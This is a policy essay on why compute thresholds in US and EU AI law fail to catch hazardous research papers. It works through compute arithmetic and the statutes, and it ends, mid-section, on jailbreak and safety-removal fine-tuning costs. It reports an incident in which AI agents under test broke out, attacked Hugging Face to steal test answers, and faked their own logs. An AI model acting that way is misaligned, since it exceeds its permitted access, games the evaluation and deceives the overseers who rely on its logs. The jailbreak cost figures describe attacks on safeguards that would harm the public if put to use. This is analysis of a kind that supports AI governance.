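# Why training-compute thresholds miss hazardous machine learning papers

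## Training compute and how much of it a research paper uses

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy treats a model, or its developer, differently. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders, such as the firm renting out the chips, can check it.

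A hazardous paper is one whose publication could materially help someone cause serious harm, whatever its authors intend. Nobody can examine every paper for this. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, counted 34,828 papers accepted at eight machine learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2024. Reviewers therefore need a test for which papers to examine. Training compute is a poor guide, partly because of what it measures, although it is the most definite number available to them in AI law.

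Biology has for years had a test based on potential misuse. The Federal Register (2014) described dual-use research of concern (DURC) as the part of well-meant life-sciences research that merits particular attention because its misuse could do so much damage. The 2012 US policy, summarised in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, applied the label to research that could reasonably be expected to produce results that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. That definition does not mention compute. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced the DURC policies, and it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

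Several authors want machine learning to have a counterpart to the life-sciences policy on dual use research of concern (DURC). *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points to biosecurity, including its publication norms, as a source of lessons for AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, went further and rewrote the seven DURC categories for language models. They argue partly from falling costs, which increase the number of people who could misuse such systems, and cite Stanford's Alpaca, a capable language model that its makers described as cheap to reproduce. If low cost is a reason to review research, a test that applies only to expensive research would exclude work that should be reviewed.

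Some evidence also suggests that authors, left alone, do not do the reviewing themselves. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on autonomous agents that use language models to attack computer systems. Authors recognised that others might misuse the work in 57% of the papers and reported a countermeasure in 15%. Some may have taken precautions they didn't report, and the tally can't show that any of these papers led to harm.

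### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers neural networks use. Here, FLOP always refers to a total, while FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast hardware computes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, a chip common in research laboratories, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

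Laws count the total computation used in training. Researchers who report anything about their computing usually report the hardware, which indicates how fast the chips could run but not for how long, so the total can't be calculated from the hardware alone.

The European Commission accepts two routes to an estimate of training compute, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. One is to track the use of the chips. The other is to calculate from the design of the model, and for language models a common rule of thumb does this in one line:

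training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that software cuts text into before the model reads it. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Training then works backwards from the error in that prediction to find out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much computation and so adds another four operations. Running a finished model needs only the first two operations, so the estimate for use is 2 × parameters × tokens.

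The rule is rough because it ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it should count only those active parameters. Neither correction matters much when the quantities being compared differ by factors of millions. The rule also agrees well enough with official figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which under the rule corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens.

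Compute figures such as 10^26 operations are easier to grasp as machine time. If an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of its rated speed, it needs about 69 hours for 10^20 operations and roughly 7,900 years for 10^26. Developers reach 10^26 by using many chips at once, and even 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days.

Cost scales the same way. Heim and Koessler assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, the long-weekend run costs $125 and the run of 10^26 operations costs $125 million. Their own figure for 10^26 is lower, about $70 million, which implies that each chip does more operations per hour. Almost no university group could afford the larger run at either price.

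### Footprint, inherited compute and reuse cost

"How much compute did this paper take?" has at least three answers, and discussions of research and compute often run them together.

A paper's compute footprint is the total number of operations used by the experiments it reports. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the footprints of a set of influential papers by adding up the training compute of every model trained in each paper. He included ablations, which are trial runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed. His estimate for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 4 × 10^19 FLOP. On the H100 assumption above, a single chip could perform that many operations in a little over a day.

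Inherited compute is the number of operations that others have already used to train a model that a paper builds on or studies. The transformer paper had none because its models were trained from scratch. Most research on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) now uses models that already exist. Hao and colleagues sorted papers on foundation models and found that only 13.3% dealt with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, while 36.1% dealt with adapting a model afterwards and 48.7% with running one. A language model did the sorting from titles and abstracts, so the percentages are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for sorting errors to explain. The models these researchers use most are from Meta's Llama family, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify the trained parameters.

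Reuse cost is the compute and money a reader needs to apply a paper's result. It depends heavily on what is released with the paper. If the release includes trained parameters, the reader can download them. If it includes only a recipe, the reader has to repeat some of the work, but seldom all of it, because the original research has already shown which attempts succeeded.

For a person worried about misuse, the most important figure is usually the compute a reader needs to reuse a paper's result, and neither the paper's footprint nor its inherited compute predicts it. The transformer paper had a small footprint and no inherited compute, but building a frontier model from its design takes a training run perhaps a few million times larger than all the paper's experiments together. A paper that introduces an open-weight model may have a footprint of 10^23 or 10^24 operations, but a reader can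 use the model without any training. A paper about how to word requests to a commercial chatbot involves no training of its own, and a reader can reuse its method by typing one request. Its inherited compute may still exceed 10^26 operations, because the developer used that much on the chatbot.

A threshold of 10^26 could include or exclude that last paper, depending on which quantity the drafters meant. Counting inherited compute would include it, along with every harmless study of the same chatbot, such as a study of its grammar. Counting the paper's footprint would exclude it. Counting the compute needed to reuse the work would also exclude it, even though that low requirement is what should worry a reviewer in this case.

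### One fine-tuning paper in numbers

Suppose that a group takes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. Their dataset holds one million tokens, roughly the length of several novels. The formula gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP.

That is about two billion times less than 10^26. At the assumed speed, an H100 does the arithmetic in two minutes for about six cents, although loading the model and setting up the software would take longer.

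Suppose further that the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The inherited compute is then

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The inherited compute is fifteen million times the footprint, but the European threshold is still about 14 times higher. The paper would fall below both laws' thresholds whether they counted its footprint, its inherited compute, or the sum of the two. The footprint is so small that adding it to the inherited compute would not change the reported figure.

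| Task | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Rent at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens | 4.8 × 10^16 | 0.03 (two minutes) | $0.06 |
| An experiment of 10^20 operations | 10^20 | 69 | $125 |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 500,000 | $900,000 |
| The European line | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $12.5 million |
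| The Californian line | 10^26 | 69 million | $125 million |

If the authors publish their data, a reader can reuse the result with at most two minutes of fine-tuning. If they publish the modified parameters, the reader needs no training at all. Real projects involve more than one run. If the group tried 200 variants, the total compute would rise to 9.6 × 10^18 operations, which is still ten million times below 10^26, and the reader would only need to copy the variant that worked best.

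Fine-tuning can use much more compute than the million-token example. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case, and at up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. For the model here, 1% would be 7.2 × 10^21 operations, or 150 billion tokens of further training. That is a serious project, costing about $9,000 in computer rental, but it is still some 1,400 times below the European threshold. The 1% figure dates from 2024. Barnett warned a year later that developers were devoting more and more compute to reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the share may well have grown at the large companies, though this would not affect the million-token example.

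### What a footprint leaves out

These footprints are estimated from published text, which leaves out some of the work, most obviously failed runs. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors and were able to compare 140 answers with the published papers. The author reported using more GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) than the paper stated in 46% of cases, and fewer in 15%. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper and often listed only the set-up used for the largest share of the work. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on what the researchers used. He adds that the work itself could have required less, because researchers with fewer chips could have used them more sparingly. This second point matters more for misuse, since someone who repeats a published method doesn't need to repeat the failed runs.

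A footprint also leaves out earlier research. Fine-tuning takes two minutes in the example because many previous groups worked out how to do it. Their experiments don't count towards this paper's footprint or its inherited compute, which covers only the training of the model itself. The footprint excludes later work too. Barnett notes that showing a new method still works at large scale can take far more compute than the paper that first proposed it.

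The compute used to run models belongs in the footprint in principle, but estimates such as Barnett's mainly add up training. The omission can be large in relative terms. If the group in the example tests its fine-tuned model on 10,000 prompts, with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer together, the 2 × parameters × tokens rule gives 1.6 × 10^17 operations, more than three times the compute used for fine-tuning. A paper that involves no training has a training compute of zero, however many queries the researchers send. For commercial products, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that serving a model to a large public can eventually take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did, and the usual estimate of training compute includes none of this.

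Some research needs a lot of hardware but almost no operations. Barnett lists ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory that training needs across many GPUs, as using negligible total operations and 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware (a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second), which is the rated speed of about fifty H100s. Such methods rearrange a calculation without changing its mathematical result, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the outcome is as good. Developers do need to check that the method runs properly on a large cluster, but a few training steps are enough for that. A count of operations would therefore put this work near zero, even though it uses many more GPUs than most academic papers.

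Hardware capacity shows how fast a paper's experiments could run, not how much compute they used. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that reported enough to calculate capacity, the median was 1,248 TFLOP/s. That equals four A100s at their rated speed, which agrees with the median of four GPUs that Hao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues say they did not measure the number of operations used.

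An upper limit on a typical paper's compute can still be estimated. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. Four A100s running continuously at full rated speed for that long would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/750 of the European threshold. No real project keeps its chips that busy, so a typical paper must use much less. The calculation combines two different samples and relies on papers that report their hardware. In 2025, only about 49% of the papers Chen and colleagues examined gave both the type and number of GPUs. A reviewer would have to ask the authors for these details to apply a compute test to the rest.

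A few very large projects pull the average number of GPUs well above that of the typical paper. Hao and colleagues found a mean of 46 GPUs against a median of four, and papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the rest. If any research comes near the legal thresholds, it is most likely to come from groups that train large models from scratch.

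## What the legal thresholds attach to

Suppose that the fine-tuning group from the worked example, which spent 4.8 × 10^16 operations modifying an 8-billion-parameter model, belongs to a university. It publishes a hazardous paper explaining its method, together with the modified parameters. None of the legal texts with compute thresholds from Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany would require anyone to examine the paper. One reason is that the group used so little compute. The paper also falls outside each text's definitions of who has duties and what those duties concern.

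| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Compute line | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Companies developing the models | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | The model's provider | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
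| European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | In use, but not binding | 10^23 for a general-purpose model; a third of the original compute for a modifier | Providers and modifiers | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents |
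| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | Large developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed in 2026 | Framework inspired by California's | AI developers | Third-party safety audits |

### The revoked federal order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that were developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

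The order defined these models mainly by danger. Such a model had broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The figure of 10^26 operations was a stopgap, to serve until the Secretary of Commerce settled on better technical conditions. (A lower figure of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.)

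The reporting requirement applied to companies, so it did not cover the university group. The group's model also had too few parameters and used far too little training compute. The wording on easy modification came closest to describing the group's work, but it applied to the original model. If a cheap fine-tune could make a large model dangerous, the company that trained the model had to report, not the person who published the fine-tuning method.

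President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal compute threshold of this kind has replaced it. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to submit advanced models for review voluntarily and directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models it covers. That process would test capabilities instead of measuring compute, but the new order still applies to models rather than papers.

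### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops a broadly capable model and places it on the European market. Heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk". Under Article 51, that depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

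A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's size, its training data and how many people use it. The 10^25 threshold is therefore not absolute, and in principle a dangerous model trained with little compute could be subject to the heavier duties. But designation requires a general-purpose model and a provider, so the Commission cannot designate a method.

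The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute above 10^23 operations, combined with an ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train and generates text, so its original developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if it releases the model under a free licence that exempts it from some documentation.

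Whether the university group takes on any of these obligations depends on how much it changed the model, which the guidelines also measure in compute.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model.

To cross the threshold for a model trained with 10^25 operations, a modifier has to use more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On the earlier assumptions about an H100's speed and rental price, that would take 2.3 million hours of chip time and cost about $4.2 million. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $300,000. The group would have to train on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it, five million times the one million tokens it used.

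A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it may instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The group's threshold would then be 3.3 × 10^22, still about 700,000 times the compute it used.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Even the project at 14% that Heim and Koessler described would have been at less than half the threshold. A modifier who exceeds it takes on duties only for the modification, such as documenting what changed and which new data were used.

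Because the rule is a ratio, someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 operations could use 3 × 10^25 operations and stay below the one-third indicator. A company that used the same amount to train a new general-purpose model would be at three times the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could presumably still treat such a modifier as a provider. But the rule measures the compute used for the modification relative to the original, and with very little training a group can change which requests a model refuses.

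### Europe's exclusions for research

The AI Act also contains two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a laboratory builds a model purely for its own experiments, the Act doesn't apply to the model or its output, even if that output is a list of dangerous molecules.

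Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model from the Act until someone places the result on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions outside the laboratory, and other European law applies throughout.

The group's experiments fit comfortably within Article 2(8), but its release of the modified parameters is harder to classify. Once anyone can download a model and use it for anything, research is arguably no longer its sole purpose, which weakens the claim to Article 2(6). Article 2(8) stops applying when a model is placed on the market, which under the Act requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A start-up that uploads a free model to attract customers is probably doing that, but a university group that uploads one alongside a paper may not be.

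Whether either exclusion applies to the release makes little difference for this paper, because the one-third rule would keep the group from becoming a provider anyway. The written method needs no exclusion, since a description of how to fine-tune a model is neither an AI system nor an AI model. The exclusions matter much more to a laboratory that trains a large model from scratch and would otherwise have a provider's duties while still experimenting.

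### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only they face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier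 AI Law*, conclude that most of the requirements therefore reach only the most compute-intensive models from the biggest companies.

The statute's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The university group's total is about 1/140 of the threshold.

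Suppose instead that the group had fine-tuned an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original run, so the modified model would seem to be a frontier model. The group would still not be a frontier developer, because that definition is based on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and somebody else used the 2 × 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, then, a modifier becomes a frontier developer, with the duties that follow, only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own.

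Little would change if the authors worked for a company the law covers. A large developer's safety framework and its duty to report incidents apply to its frontier models, so neither covers a staff paper about an 8-billion-parameter model. If the paper were about the company's own frontier model, the duty to publish a report would begin when the company deployed a new or substantially modified version. Deployment means making the model available to somebody else, which publishing a description of an experiment doesn't do.

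SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Developers therefore don't have to answer for a chatbot that repeats a textbook. But once a hazardous method appears in a public paper, a model's ability to recite it also stops counting as a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has no provision for reviewing whether the paper should have been published.

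California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists their exclusion among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Those changes also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

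A small part of the wider version remains in the whistleblower protections, which cover risks from a frontier developer's foundation models of any size. They protect only those frontier developer employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents.

The numbers could change, because the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour a measure like compute, and neither leads towards reviewing papers, because the department's task is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier of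 AI development.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a somewhat stricter bill than SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required transparency and incident reports and barred the release of models that pose certain risks. It covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, including by adopting its $500 million revenue threshold.

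The June 2025 New York text explicitly excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. SB 53 has no such exclusion and has hardly needed one, given what 10^26 operations cost. The New York text also covered models without enormous training runs of their own if they were made by distillation (training a new model to imitate a frontier model's outputs) and the computing cost more than $5 million. This was a serious attempt to deal with capability passing cheaply from one model to another, but $5 million is about eighty million times the six cents that the group's fine-tuning run cost.

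The New York text would therefore not cover the group, because its work wouldn't meet the definition of "frontier model" and the group wouldn't meet that of "large developer". The exclusion for universities would also apply. A hobbyist or a small company publishing the same paper wouldn't have that exclusion, but would still fall outside the text under the same two definitions.

Illinois went further than either state on enforcement. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), SB 315 is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the Illinois framework among those that SB 53 inspired. If Illinois also adopted California's definitions, the same wording leaves the paper outside the law. Auditors can make it harder for a developer to ignore its duties,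 but requiring them does not extend those duties to a research group the law doesn't cover.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, about half a year after the law took effect, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Pho (2026) described the attack in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. During an internal cybersecurity test, the agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

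At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He could have meant either the compute threshold or the definition of a critical safety incident.

Most of the evidence points to the definition of an incident rather than the revenue or compute thresholds. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and in October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that recent OpenAI models had already passed 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which concerns the kind of incident.

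The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, or theft of, a frontier model's parameters that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

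Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face intrusion, so deception is the only remaining criterion. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a good deal like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply. The remaining question, whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, is a matter of judgement, and the state could have judged it differently.

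Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" for an incident report when the law passed. If she meant the compute line, her account conflicts with the outside estimates for OpenAI, but she may have meant the severity of incidents. The compute line could also have been a factor if the specific model behind the agents fell below 10^26, though no official is reported as saying so.

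The state published its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and create a power to order shutdowns in an emergency. Expanding incident reporting would make sense if the definition of an incident had been too narrow, but this is an inference, because the summary doesn't attribute the Hugging Face gap to either definition.

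State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and Wiener is not a neutral judge of it. The attorney general has announced a separate investigation, so the state may still act on an incident that falls outside the reporting duty.

The company had no duty to report an actual break-in by its own models, even though SB 53 was written for companies like it. A paper that only explained how to carry out such a break-in would be even further from triggering the law's reporting duty, because that duty starts with an incident involving a developer's own frontier model.

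### The argument over a federal 10^25 line

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had been showing US lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, the Commerce Department could under the bill ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

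On 30 November David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would also cover developers of less capable systems. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rules would favour the companies already in the lead.

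EconoTimes says his remarks followed an appeal for federal legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it doesn't name a bill or quote any text. The figure may come from Anthropic's draft or a later version, but the attribution is uncertain. Anthropic was still revising the draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the text translates its published framework into legislative language and promising changes to the part that overrides state law.

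Sacks's objection has some force for companies. At the price assumed earlier, chip rental costs about $12.5 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $1.25 billion for one of 10^27. Some firms can afford the smaller run and would find audits a burden, though a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would spare most of them. The objection is weaker for his "independent developers", few of whom would reach the threshold. An individual who fine-tunes open-weight models uses far less compute than that.

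The whole argument is about which companies should be covered. Changing the threshold tenfold, from California's figure to the one Sacks opposes, would not affect the university group's paper.

Other federal proposals concentrate on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that, according to Lau and colleagues, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo two outside audits a year. It would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risks and the same two members' FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a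 federal act could displace parts of the state laws described above.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won large majorities in the midterm elections, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks that would be hard at the present level of concern without greatly weakening the rules.

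## Papers on defeating a model's safeguards

Developers of the largest models work hard to make them refuse dangerous requests, and researchers regularly publish ways around these refusals. The safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. Jailbreak papers describe inputs that get a harmful answer from an unmodified model. In fine-tuning papers, researchers change the model's parameters with a little more training, after which it refuses much less.

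Either kind of paper usually needs very little compute, because it starts from a model that someone else has already trained. A language model acquires its knowledge of chemistry or programming in pre-training, which takes most of the compute, and developers train it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) say in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning in most cases only modulates a model's general capabilities. An attacker can therefore rely on the capabilities the model already has, and only needs to undo the small, late part of training that taught it to refuse, or find a request which that part didn't cover. Such a paper uses very little compute itself but inherits a large amount from the original model, and the danger comes from the capabilities that the inherited compute produced.

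### What the attacks cost

The best-known fine-tuning studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models now far behind the frontier. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-parameter version. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through the fine-tuning access its developer offered to customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the cheapest attack, in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

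At the speed and rental price assumed earlier for an H100, $200 pays for 111 hours:

111 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about 1/60,000 of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and the true figure is probably lower, since computing cost more per operation in 2023. Meta said it trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model, so removing the safeguards took less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to train it.

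In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives estimates of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimated cost of finding one for either model is above $14,200.

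| Attack | Reported cost | Operations the money would buy | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 60 million |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 60,000 |
| Finding a universal jailbreak, Grok 4.5 | $58 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 200,000 |
| Finding a universal jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 45,000 |
| Searching without success, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | $14,200 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 900 |

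The conversion errs toward overstating the papers' compute, which makes the threshold more likely to catch them. It treats every dollar as chip rental and none as the developer's profit, and it includes compute used to run models. If it counted only training compute, the three jailbreak rows would be zero.

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its software, which combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Anyone else would have to build that software first. A skilled attacker would do better than the headline figures, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A person who copies a working jailbreak out of a paper needs neither the software nor the expertise.

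### What researchers have found since 2025

Safeguards on closed models have improved, though unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. It cites a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. FAR.AI found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

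The clean results for the other two models mean only that they withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) In December, the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of model safety. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

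Open-weight models are harder to protect. Since the early fine-tuning studies, researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested these defences with attacks that don't train the model at all, and found that the defences helped but left the harmful knowledge from pre-training in place. Papers on attacking open-weight models can therefore also involve no training compute.

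Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model seems to work better, because an attack that gets past the model's refusals then exposes little of it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

### Attacks that need a lot of compute

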